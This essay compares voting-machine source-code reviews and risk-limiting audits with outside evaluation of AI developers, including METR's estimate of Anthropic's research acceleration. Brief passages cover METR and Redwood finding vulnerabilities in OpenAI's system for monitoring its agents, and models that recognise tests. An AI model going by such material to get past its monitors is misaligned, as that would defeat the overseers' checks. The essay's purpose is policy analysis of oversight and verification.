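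The largest code team worked on Sequoia's system, which had more than 800,000 lines. Blaze (2007) reports in *California voting systems code review now released* that he and seven colleagues spent their first week setting up computers while they waited for the code. They worked in a small, windowless room at Berkeley with its own lock and alarm, a safe for the disk drives and a network with no outside connection. By the end, they were working around the clock. Each had about 100,000 lines to cover in a matter of weeks, so they can't have studied every line with equal care.

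Blaze's team had no voting machines, which were in Sacramento with the red teams, so the two groups working on Sequoia's system collaborated closely. This division of work is sensible because people with the machine can test attacks on the parts of the system that look weak to those reading the code.

All three systems had serious security problems. Sequoia had invented its own way of encrypting passwords, which only added the same few characters to the end of each one. Hart had left out encryption in some places. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Diebold's touchscreens also stored votes with timestamps in the order people cast them, so someone who had noted the order in which people voted could work out their choices.

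The most alarming finding was that one person with no special access could infect every machine in a county. In Diebold's case, the attacker would put malicious data on one memory card. When officials uploaded the card's results on election night, the data would take over the county's central computer. That computer would write infected cards for the next election, which would infect the voting machines at the polling places.

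Blaze had expected to need ingenuity to find flaws, but he found elementary programming mistakes. His team saw no sign that Sequoia had planted a backdoor. He doubted that reviewers could detect a well-hidden one, and he thought an attacker wouldn't need one.

### The vendors' objection

The vendors complained that the tests were unfair. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* quotes Hart's objection that the researchers had "unfettered access" to its documents and source code, which a real attacker would lack. Sequoia called the procedures "unrealistic", and Diebold had similar concerns. In a real election, counties lock up the machines, seal them and watch who touches them.

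The red teams left these safeguards out on purpose. Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, explains that they made no assumptions about precautions that vendors, the state or counties might have taken. Their results show how well the machines resist an attacker who has got past the safeguards, but not how likely anyone is to get past them in a particular county.

Blaze replied that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' own security features didn't work, and the code reviews had found the reasons. The ABC report notes that some of the Sequoia attacks required no knowledge of the source code, which weakens Hart's argument about access. The vendors were right that the review didn't measure the risk in an actual election. But it made clear that almost everything depended on a county's locks and seals, and a county has to know that to judge whether they are good enough.

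Evaluators of AI models face the same choice. Testing a model with its filters switched off shows what it could do if the filters failed. A developer can fairly object to presenting the result as the risk to the public, but not to the test itself.

### What Bowen decided

State law required six months' notice before a withdrawal of approval could affect an election, and California had moved its presidential primary to February 5, 2008. Bowen therefore had to decide by August 3, two weeks after the reviewers finished.

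Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately approved them again with conditions. This put every rule for a system into one document, according to Government Technology. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens for early voting, but on election day each polling place could have only one, to meet the legal duty to serve voters with disabilities. Lawrence (2007) reported in *Calif. tightens voting machine standards* that Bowen also banned modem and wireless connections and required officials to count by hand every vote cast on a Diebold or Sequoia machine. She didn't limit the number of Hart machines, according to SC Media.

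These conditions addressed the vendors' objection in practice. The reviewers had judged the machines without safeguards, and Bowen then decided which safeguards would make up for the faults. Blaze thought the systems needed rebuilding from the ground up and wasn't sure any practical procedures could make them acceptably safe.

ES&S fared worse at first. According to Bowen's order on its InkaVote Plus system, used in Los Angeles County, the company agreed to take part only on June 25 and sent the last required items the next day, too late for testing. Bowen withdrew the system's approval outright. Reviewers then examined it separately, and she approved it with conditions on January 2, 2008, a month before the primary.

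Vendors that cooperated slowly faced no such penalty. *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes Bishop's complaint that the study began only in mid-June (the EFF says May 31) and that the state refused to extend the July 20 deadline. Some documents arrived on July 13, too late to help the red teams, and some useful software never arrived. Schneier, a security expert, warned that a vendor with better-hidden flaws might learn to stall and then claim that its system had survived vigorous testing.

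The delays did little harm in this case because the flaws were so easy to find. If the reviewers had found nothing, the lost week and the missing software would have mattered a great deal. A report that clears a system should therefore list what the owner supplied late or not at all.

### Ohio repeats the exercise

Later in 2007, Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar review called EVEREST. Academic teams had about ten weeks to study systems from Hart, ES&S and Premier, the new name for Diebold's voting business. Blaze led the group that read ES&S's code.

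That code was the most important difference from the California review. Bowen's main review had missed ES&S because the company joined late, and an earlier Florida study had covered only the firmware of one touchscreen. The Ohio team examined the touchscreens, ballot scanners and central software together. It found weak access controls, errors in handling incoming data, poor protection against software replacement, and faulty cryptography. As in California, an attack could spread from one part of the system to the rest.

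Brunner recommended that Ohio replace its touchscreens with paper ballots counted by scanners at central locations.

The Ohio review makes California's more convincing. It covered two of the same vendors under a different state's contract, with California's published reports available to check, and it found the same kinds of mistakes in a third vendor's products. The two reviews weren't entirely independent, since some researchers worked on both, but a reader who suspected bias could look for someone with access to the code and ask whether the faults were there.

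### One question in Sarasota County

A review can also start with a specific event that needs explaining. After about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County recorded no vote in the 2006 race for Congress, Florida's government asked academics whether the software in ES&S's iVotronic touchscreen machines could have caused this. Their review was separate from the lawsuit in which a judge refused the losing candidate's experts access to the same code. *SAIT Software Review Team Participates* (2007), an announcement from Florida State University's SAIT Laboratory, which led the work, calls it the first academic source-code review commissioned by state officials for an audit of a contested federal election. Wagner and Bishop were on the team.

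The reviewers worked backwards from the missing votes, looking for a fault that would lose votes in one race at a far higher rate than in the others without stopping the machine. They traced the program from the terminal's startup, through the voter's selections, to the creation of the stored ballot. They spent hundreds of hours reading the code and ran tools that search for errors automatically.

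*Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic* (2007) gives the reviewers' unanimous opinion that the firmware did not cause or contribute to the missing votes, but adds that this kind of analysis of such a complex system offers "no guarantees".

This is much better evidence than a general statement that reviewers found nothing wrong, because these reviewers knew what they were looking for. But it applies only to the code they read, and Rubin (2007), in *The FSU report on the ES&S iVotronic used in Sarasota County*, pointed out that they could study only the software that was supposed to be on the machines.

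The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later filled part of this gap. It checked the software on 115 of the county's 1,500 machines. If a tenth of the machines had carried different software, a random sample of that size would almost certainly have included at least one. The GAO also watched ES&S rebuild the firmware from the source code that Florida held in escrow, to confirm that the source matched the program used in the county. That is a good use of an escrow deposit, although the rebuild took place at the manufacturer's own facility. The GAO still claimed only "increased assurance" that the machines hadn't contributed to the undervote.

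Some explanations remained possible. A program that altered votes and then erased itself would have left normal software behind for the GAO to find. This suspicion had some basis, because the Florida team had also found serious security flaws in the machines. Edward Felten noted in Princeton CITP's *Sarasota Voting Machines Insecure* that these included many bugs a virus could exploit. He wrote on Freedom to Tinker that he wanted a closer look at the pattern of missing votes and at the hardware, which a code review can't test.

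However, an attacker trying to steal the race would have had little reason to leave thousands of conspicuous blanks, and the ballot's confusing layout was a simpler explanation. The software was probably not to blame, but the code review alone couldn't establish that, and nobody could rerun the election with a clearer ballot.

In an article on penetration testing, Bishop writes that a tester can claim at most that the particular flaws they looked for are absent. The Florida report is strongest when read this way. It ruled out one kind of cause and left the others for someone else to investigate.

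### Mojave Research and the 2020 election

A finding that someone could alter votes does not show whether anyone did, which may be what the reviewers' sponsor wants to know. In August, executives of Mojave Research, which had examined voting systems for the federal government, told the DEF CON hacking conference that their work had ended abruptly. *Voting machine researchers say federal work abruptly ended* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they had found vulnerabilities but no evidence that anyone had altered votes.

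The executives said the government had been preparing to expand the company's work. They linked the pressure they later faced to Kurt Olsen, an adviser to President Trump who had helped challenge the 2020 election result. This is the company's account, and a contractor that has lost work has a reason to blame politics. But the finding was ordinary, since Halderman also found ways to change votes in Georgia and knew of no case in which anyone had used them.

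To find out whether someone exploited a weakness, investigators need evidence from the election itself, such as paper ballots, logs and machines that officials have kept untouched. Even then, a skilled attacker may have erased the traces. "No evidence of altered votes" can therefore mean either that investigators looked where alteration would have shown and found none, or that the evidence no longer existed. Investigators should state which in their report.

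California's reviewers were better protected from a sponsor who disliked their findings. Bowen had published draft criteria before the work began and put the final ones in a contract with a university, so it would have been awkward for her to end the review over its results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

This autumn, METR asked a much less familiar question, whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. The second part matters because AI that helps build better AI could set off a cycle of accelerating progress, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems.

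METR's work lasted from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the review and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The staff time comes to roughly 28 person-weeks, more than twice what Halderman's team spent on Georgia's machines. METR studied benchmark scores, headcount, internal use of AI and the computing power used in training. It also saw internal forecasts of a future model's performance, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

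Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never tried out the unreleased models and didn't ask to. METR was studying the company's rate of progress, so records were more useful than querying one model. The omission would have been strange in a test for dangerous abilities.

Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks whose results can be graded clearly, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised them.

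The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access.

Inside access mattered for this result. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave the figure as about 1.7. Someone who saw only the released models could have argued that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then returned to its usual pace. The newer internal models made that explanation harder to defend.

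### How firm the estimate is

METR's statistical range for the 1.9 figure, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Uncertainty about the method is at least as important. Nobody can directly measure how much harder one task is than another, so to combine benchmarks an analyst has to make assumptions about how the difficulty of their tasks is distributed. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those assumptions, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

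The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A slow spell at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later change look bigger than it was.

METR therefore also relied on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted from the public report. McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

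The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

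Employees' estimates of their own productivity don't settle the matter. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent. Also, someone who writes an experiment in minutes may still wait days for a training run.

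Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to show that twelve and two could both be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Progress in AI comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, doubling the overall pace of progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.

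Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With computing power unchanged, discovering methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

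The calculation shows that the staff's answers aren't absurd, but its result depends on assuming equal weights. Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. According to a note on his analysis, others at METR disagree.

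### METR's review of the August risk report

Alongside this assessment, METR reviewed the section on the same subject in Anthropic's public August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

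Anthropic and METR disagreed over how to describe a research speedup of close to two times. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version, which METR also read and Brinsa describes, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

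A factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises the policy, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

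They could disagree even if they accepted every number in METR's report. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic had a period of unusually fast progress during or before those months, progress at twice METR's baseline would still fall short of the threshold. The policy would be easier to apply if it named the index, the baseline dates and the method of calculation.

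METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject before, finding in May that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed. It also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. An outside reviewer can make criticisms like these without access to secret systems, by checking whether the evidence supports the claim.

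### Faults that a second expert can check

Blaze's team said that Sequoia's password encryption added the same characters every time. Any programmer with the code could confirm this in minutes, without having to trust the team or share its opinion of touchscreens. Once the flaw was confirmed, experts could still argue about how much it mattered if the equipment was kept in a guarded warehouse.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems. METR hasn't verified this, but someone with access could do so by repeating the attacks.

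METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration can't be confirmed in that way. Two competent analysts with the same data could make different assumptions about task difficulty and get estimates of 1.3 and 2.5. To say how much of the change is due to AI, they would also have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. An experiment could help with small tasks by letting some programmers use AI and others not, as METR did in 2025. But a company is unlikely to deprive half its researchers of AI for a year to measure the effect on its overall progress.

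This difficulty is unlikely to pass soon. According to METR's report, the top models are running out of room to improve on Anthropic's benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

It would help to agree on the method before anyone sees the data, as California did with its criteria. A second team could analyse the same records separately, and readers could see from the difference between the two results how much depends on judgement. The evaluators would need to revise the method from time to time so that developers couldn't train their models to suit it. It was useful for METR to report that its team wasn't unanimous, and to have a colleague check the work of a member who had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

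A review of judgements also depends more heavily on the owner's cooperation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR could only report that the check had not happened. In California, by contrast, Bowen withdrew approval of ES&S's system when the company failed to cooperate in time, and ES&S had to submit to a review to regain approval.

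## Checking results without trusting the software

In 2008, a project in Humboldt County, California, rescanned the county's paper ballots after the November election and got a different total. The county's election software had silently dropped a batch of 197 ballots. The project could detect the error without finding the bug because the county still had the paper ballots.

Code review can't give that kind of assurance. Florida's reviewers spent hundreds of hours on the iVotronic's code and still offered no guarantees. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack of NIST argue in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006) that finding every error in any large, complex program is either impossible or extremely expensive. Two transposed characters can be enough to create a serious fault.

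Testing can miss such faults too. Rivest and Wack mention a machine that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000, a fault that a test with a few hundred ballots would never have revealed. This fault lost 4,400 ballots in Carteret County and led to North Carolina's escrow law.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack proposed judging voting systems by whether anyone could discover a wrong result. They call a system software-independent if a bug or alteration in its programs, even one that everybody has missed, could never make the result wrong without leaving some way to find out. The software may still miscount, but it must be possible to detect the miscount without relying on the software.

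Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any program in the system. If the adversary could then rig an election without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. A paperless touchscreen fails this test, but a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because officials can count the ballots themselves.

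A system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without holding the election again. Whether they can depends partly on the law. Officials can use a paper record to establish the right result if it legally counts as the ballot, but if it only shows that something went wrong, they may have to ask everyone to vote again.

Version 2.0 of the federal voting guidelines requires systems to be auditable. In *Election integrity requires free software*, Kooyman (2026) reads this as a call for free software, whose source code anyone may study and change. Publishing the code would help people find faults, but auditing a result requires a record of the votes that doesn't depend on the software. If a county keeps its hand-marked ballots, it has such a record even when the scanner's code is secret. A touchscreen without paper leaves no such record, even if its code is open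 source.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper ballots can confirm a result only if someone checks them. All 50 states and Washington, D.C. conduct some kind of post-election audit, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, but many recount a fixed share of precincts or machines, however close the race was. In a risk-limiting audit, officials keep checking randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the method in 2008. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that 16 states now use it.

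The most efficient version compares individual ballots with the machine's reading of them:

1. Officials set the risk limit, the largest chance they will accept that the audit leaves a wrong winner in place. Ideally the law sets it, so that nobody can relax the scrutiny for one race.
2. They check that the paper is complete, using a count of voters that doesn't come from the voting system, and list how many ballots are in each box.
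3. They commit to the machine's reading of every ballot, called a cast vote record, and confirm that these records add up to a win for the reported winner.
4. Only then do they draw the sample, starting from a random number that they generate in public.
5. Workers fetch each chosen ballot, read it by eye and compare it with its record.
6. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit stops. If it isn't, workers check more ballots, up to a full hand count that replaces the reported result.

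Texas used this method for the first time in November, when officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start the random selection. Georgia did the same for a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Officials roll the dice after the machines produce their results, so a cheat can't know in advance which ballots will be checked and need to be consistent.

A 5 percent risk limit means that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of reaching the full hand count that would reveal this. It is not the probability that the reported winner is wrong. The guarantee holds whether the error came from a bug, a careless clerk or a hacker who knew the audit procedure.

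### Why 330 ballots can be enough

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 2 percent of all ballots. If Bob really won or tied, errors must have added at least that much to Alice's lead. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to her lead, by counting a vote for Bob as a vote for Alice, so at least 1 percent of the ballots must be wrong. If 1 percent are wrong, the chance that 299 randomly drawn ballots include none of them is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. An audit that checks about 300 random ballots and finds no discrepancies would therefore meet a 5 percent risk limit.

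Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, set out a widely used formula that also allows for errors. When the audit finds no discrepancies, it reduces to:

sample size = 2 × γ × ln(1/risk limit) ÷ margin

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and γ (gamma) is the error inflation factor, which must be at least 1. With γ at 1, the formula gives the 300 ballots above, but one vote for Bob recorded as a vote for Alice would force a full hand count. Raising γ to 1.1 lets the audit recover from such an error and increases the sample to 2 × 1.1 × 2.996 ÷ 0.02, or about 330 ballots. With the same γ and a 10 percent margin, the sample is about 66 ballots.

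Officials must choose γ before they look at any ballots. *rlacalc*, an online calculator for these audits, suggests 1.1 or 1.2 if they expect many two-vote errors.

The formula uses the diluted margin, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by all the ballots in the pile, including blank and invalid ones. If a race appears on only half of a county's ballots, a 4 percent lead among those ballots becomes a diluted margin of 2 percent when officials draw from the whole pile. They can halve the sample by first separating out the ballots that contain the race. The formula doesn't otherwise depend on the number of voters, so a diluted margin of 2 percent needs 330 ballots in a county of 50,000 voters or a state of 5 million.

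A discrepancy that had helped the winner makes the audit longer. If the machine recorded a blank ballot as a vote for Alice, it overstated Alice's lead by one vote. If it recorded a vote for Bob as a vote for Alice, the overstatement is two votes. With a 5 percent risk limit and γ at 1.1, the totals are:

| Diluted margin | No discrepancies | One 1-vote overstatement | One 2-vote overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
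| 10% | 66 | 80 | 119 |
| 2% | 330 | 397 | 594 |
| 1% | 660 | 793 | 1,187 |

An error that hurt the reported winner shortens the audit slightly. If workers can't find a ballot, auditors assume whatever is worst for the reported winner, as *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) describes. This means nobody can help the reported winner by losing ballots.

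American counties can rarely compare every ballot in this way. Spertus, Glazer and Stark (2025), in *Dice, but don’t slice*, explain that precinct scanners deliberately don't link each record to its ballot, because the link could reveal how someone voted. Officials can instead use ballot polling, in which they ignore the machine's readings and draw ballots until the winner's lead in the sample is convincing. In a close race this takes far more ballots, about 15,000 on average when two candidates are separated by 2 percent.

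Newer methods reduce the number of ballot cards officials must check. With ONEAudit, if a ballot has no linked record, officials use the average for its batch instead. Spertus and colleagues estimate that an improved version could have confirmed San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race by checking about 100 ballot cards. Georgia tabulated more than 231,000 cards in its 2022 audit, and Stark (2023) calculates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300.

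It is hard to convince a suspicious public that such small samples are enough. After Texas announced its audit, the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called it "worse than useless" and demanded a count of every ballot, Radcliffe reports. But the margin in the audited Senate race was about 12 points, and a few hundred sampled ballots are very strong evidence about a lead that large. A full hand count takes much longer, and observers can't easily tell whether tired counters did it accurately. Logan also wanted officials to check whether voters were eligible, which a risk-limiting audit doesn't do.

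### Conditions for a meaningful audit

Mohanty and colleagues call an audit of an unreliable paper trail "security theater". If someone has replaced the ballots in a box, the workers who audit them will confirm the wrong winner. Another critic of the Texas audit, the activist Joe Oltmann, demanded that officials publish every custody record. Oltmann has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, but the audit does depend on custody records. Verified Voting defines chain of custody as an unbroken record of who controlled every ballot and piece of equipment until officials archive it. Its recommendations include verified signatures and access limited to what each worker's job requires.

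Officials also need to know how many ballots there should be. Mohanty and colleagues note a concern that an Indian voting machine could add an electronic vote and print a matching slip while no voter was looking. The paper and electronic totals would then agree. Officials could detect the extra votes by comparing the total with the number of voters who signed in, but only if software didn't produce that number too. For this reason, Rivest considers an electronic poll book software-dependent if it has no paper record.

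The last condition is that a definite correct answer exists. Each ballot shows a choice, election law has rules for reading unclear marks, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Rivest acknowledges that software might influence voters by displaying one candidate's name slightly more brightly. Software independence doesn't cover this, because there is no correct outcome to compare with until voters have chosen. If the ballot's layout caused people to overlook the race in Sarasota County, paper wouldn't have settled the dispute, because it would have shown 18,000 genuine blanks.

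### Voters who don't check machine-marked ballots

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, points out that if tampered software makes a touchscreen like Georgia's print the wrong name on a ballot, an audit will repeat the error because the paper itself is wrong, so only the voter can catch it.

University of Michigan researchers ran a mock election with machines that deliberately misprinted ballots. Only 40 percent of participants checked their ballots without prompting, and only 6.6 percent of voters discovered the errors (*Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws*, 2020). In real elections, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that fewer than half of the more than 4,000 voters observed in 39 Georgia precincts checked their printouts. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that about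 half the voters at another polling place didn't look at all, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. Marilyn Marks, who co-wrote that study, leads the Coalition for Good Governance, which sued Georgia over its machines, but the other studies found similar habits.

Voters can find errors when they try. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), participants who were required to compare their printouts with a list of their intended choices made only 4 mistakes in 1,440 contests. But many voters see no reason to check. The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* found that many assumed the machine or "the cloud" had already recorded their vote.

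Rivest assumed that enough voters would notice misprints and suggested more voter education if they didn't. The Michigan figures show how weak that protection could be. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a county and tampered machines switch 1 percent of the ballots from Bob to Alice, which moves the margin by 2 points. If 6.6 percent of the affected voters notice, officials will hear from 66 people. They will also hear from some voters who pressed the wrong name themselves. Even if officials suspected tampering, they couldn't work out the true totals from the complaints.

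*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) argues that sensible auditing procedures could still give officials confidence in the machines. Watching for an unusual number of spoiled ballots would help, but Stark and Xie's work suggests that testing alone couldn't rule out a carefully targeted attack. Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, defends the machines with an audit of ballot images from June's election, in which every error came from a hand-marked ballot, according to The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026). Machines avoid faint and stray marks, but ballot images can't show whether a machine printed what the voter chose.

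Most people should mark ballots by hand, with machines available for voters who need them. A blind voter may still need software to read the printout aloud. Rivest and Wack accepted that a system could be software-independent for most voters but not for such a voter.

### AI answers that people can check

A few AI outputs are easier to verify than an election result. If a model outputs two factors of a number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Computer-checked mathematical proofs extend this to much harder problems. A mathematician states a theorem in a language such as Lean, and the model writes a proof in the same language. A small program called a kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. This check works even if the developer kept the weights secret or changed the model halfway through.

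People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. They also have to trust the kernel, which is software. But the kernel is far smaller than a voting system, its code is public, and sceptics can run the proof through a checker someone else wrote, so this is good enough for most purposes.

The same technique can prove that a program meets a written specification. But if the specification leaves out something important, the program can meet it and still do harm. A proof is useful only if people can say in advance exactly what a correct answer is.

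Some routine decisions have a similar standard of correctness. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide whether applicants meet a fixed income limit. The office could draw 300 completed cases at random and have trained staff decide them again from the original payslips, without seeing the model's answers. If they found no errors, the office could rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more at the same 5 percent risk limit. It would need to commit to the model's decisions before drawing the sample, as election officials do. That order would also avoid much of the difficulty with models that recognise tests, because the model would have decided every case before anyone chose which ones to check.

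An election audit can tolerate a few mistakes because it only has to confirm the winner, but a single action by an AI agent may be catastrophic. If an agent took one catastrophic action in every million, an auditor would have to examine about 3 million randomly chosen actions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

Most of what people ask frontier models to do also has no equivalent of the payslip. When a model advises someone to leave a job, nobody can observe how staying would have turned out. When an agent reorganises a company's files, a record of its actions doesn't show whether its vague instructions permitted them. Risk forecasts are even harder to check. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1 percent and another at 5 percent, a year without a catastrophe fits both forecasts almost equally well.

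### Logs and incident reports

Investigators who have no independent record of the right answer can still ask for a reliable record of what the system did. A developer can make changes to a log detectable by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry would change every later hash. If the developer sent the latest hash to a regulator every day, the regulator could detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

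Hashing protects entries after the system writes them, but it doesn't ensure that they are true or complete. A faulty or malicious program can write a false entry, and the hashes will protect that entry too. Sarasota's paperless touchscreens had the same weakness.

A second log kept by someone else would be better. For elections, this would mean two vendors' systems each keeping an electronic record, which Rivest and Wack rejected because voters would still be relying on software. For AI agents, a second log may be the best evidence available. A bank has its own record of a payment an agent made, and a cloud provider has a record of how many chips a developer used. The agent can't easily change either record. Investigators could compare these records with the developer's log and look for missing entries.

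Incident reports add information that a log may lack, such as whether anyone was hurt. But they depend on people noticing a problem, recognising its cause and deciding to report it, so they have some of the same weaknesses as voters' checks of printed ballots. Few reports may mean that a model is safe, or that its failures looked like ordinary mistakes. The number of reports also depends on how the law defines a reportable incident, and even the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's mandatory reporting rule.

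A regulator could test how honestly a developer reports incidents by sampling its logs, mainly for risky actions, and having outside experts judge which entries the developer should have reported. The experts could then compare their list with the reports the developer filed. The logs would need enough detail for the experts to decide, so the experts would have to see some users' private conversations. The test would still miss incidents that the system never logged.

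## Deciding what becomes public

Reviewers who have read secret software or worked inside an AI company usually write a report, which tends to contain some of the secrets. Someone then has to decide how much of it to publish. The owner has an interest in removing embarrassing passages as well as dangerous ones, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind was removed.

### Ways to release a review

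| Form of release | What it protects | Who can't check the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nothing, since rivals and attackers can read it too | Nobody is excluded, though few people have the expertise |
| Public report with a confidential annex | Attack instructions and trade secrets, which go in the annex | Anyone who may not read the annex |
| Redacted report | Whatever passages the owner or a judge removes | Readers, who may not know what kind of evidence is missing |
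| Delayed release | Users while the vendor repairs a fault, or the owner's commercial lead | Everyone outside until the release date, including people who must decide sooner |
| Report to officials only | Nearly everything, including the owner's reputation | The public, other experts and often legislators |

A confidential annex can withhold the same facts as redaction, but reviewers who plan an annex write a public report that makes sense without it. With redaction, someone else usually cuts the finished report and may remove the step that made a conclusion convincing.

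Delaying publication works best when the delay has a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so the vendor knows that stalling won't keep the flaw secret. Halderman's report on Georgia's touchscreen voting machines had no such deadline and stayed sealed for almost two years.

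Telling only officials makes sense for a flaw that nobody can yet repair. But the officials who receive the report may have approved the faulty system, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

### What election authorities hold back

California's 2007 reviewers wrote public reports and gave the Secretary of State confidential ones with the details an attacker would want. Ohio's reviewers did much the same later that year. Anyone could read that one memory card might infect a whole county's machines, but the public reports left out the instructions for making such a card.

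The public loses little from this division when the finding is a security flaw. A county can lock up its memory cards, and a legislator can vote to replace the machines, without knowing how to write the virus.

The EAC posts its laboratories' test plans and reports on its website but keeps the source code confidential. Its certification manual requires a vendor to identify the trade secrets in whatever it submits. If someone asks for that material, the EAC notifies the vendor, considers any objection and decides for itself whether to release it. If the EAC decides to release it, the vendor can sue.

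Deposited code needs more protection than a report, because a competitor could otherwise obtain it by filing a public-records request. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to claim by ruling that a business doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies as confidential at least when the business keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

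States have their own exemptions. Under Wisconsin's escrow law, the state's elections commission must refuse public-records requests for the deposited software, and Illinois exempts deposited code too. These rules are reasonable as long as they cover the code and not reviewers' conclusions about it. ES&S and Dominion tried to extend Wisconsin's confidentiality rule to the conclusions of Jill Stein's experts, but the courts refused.

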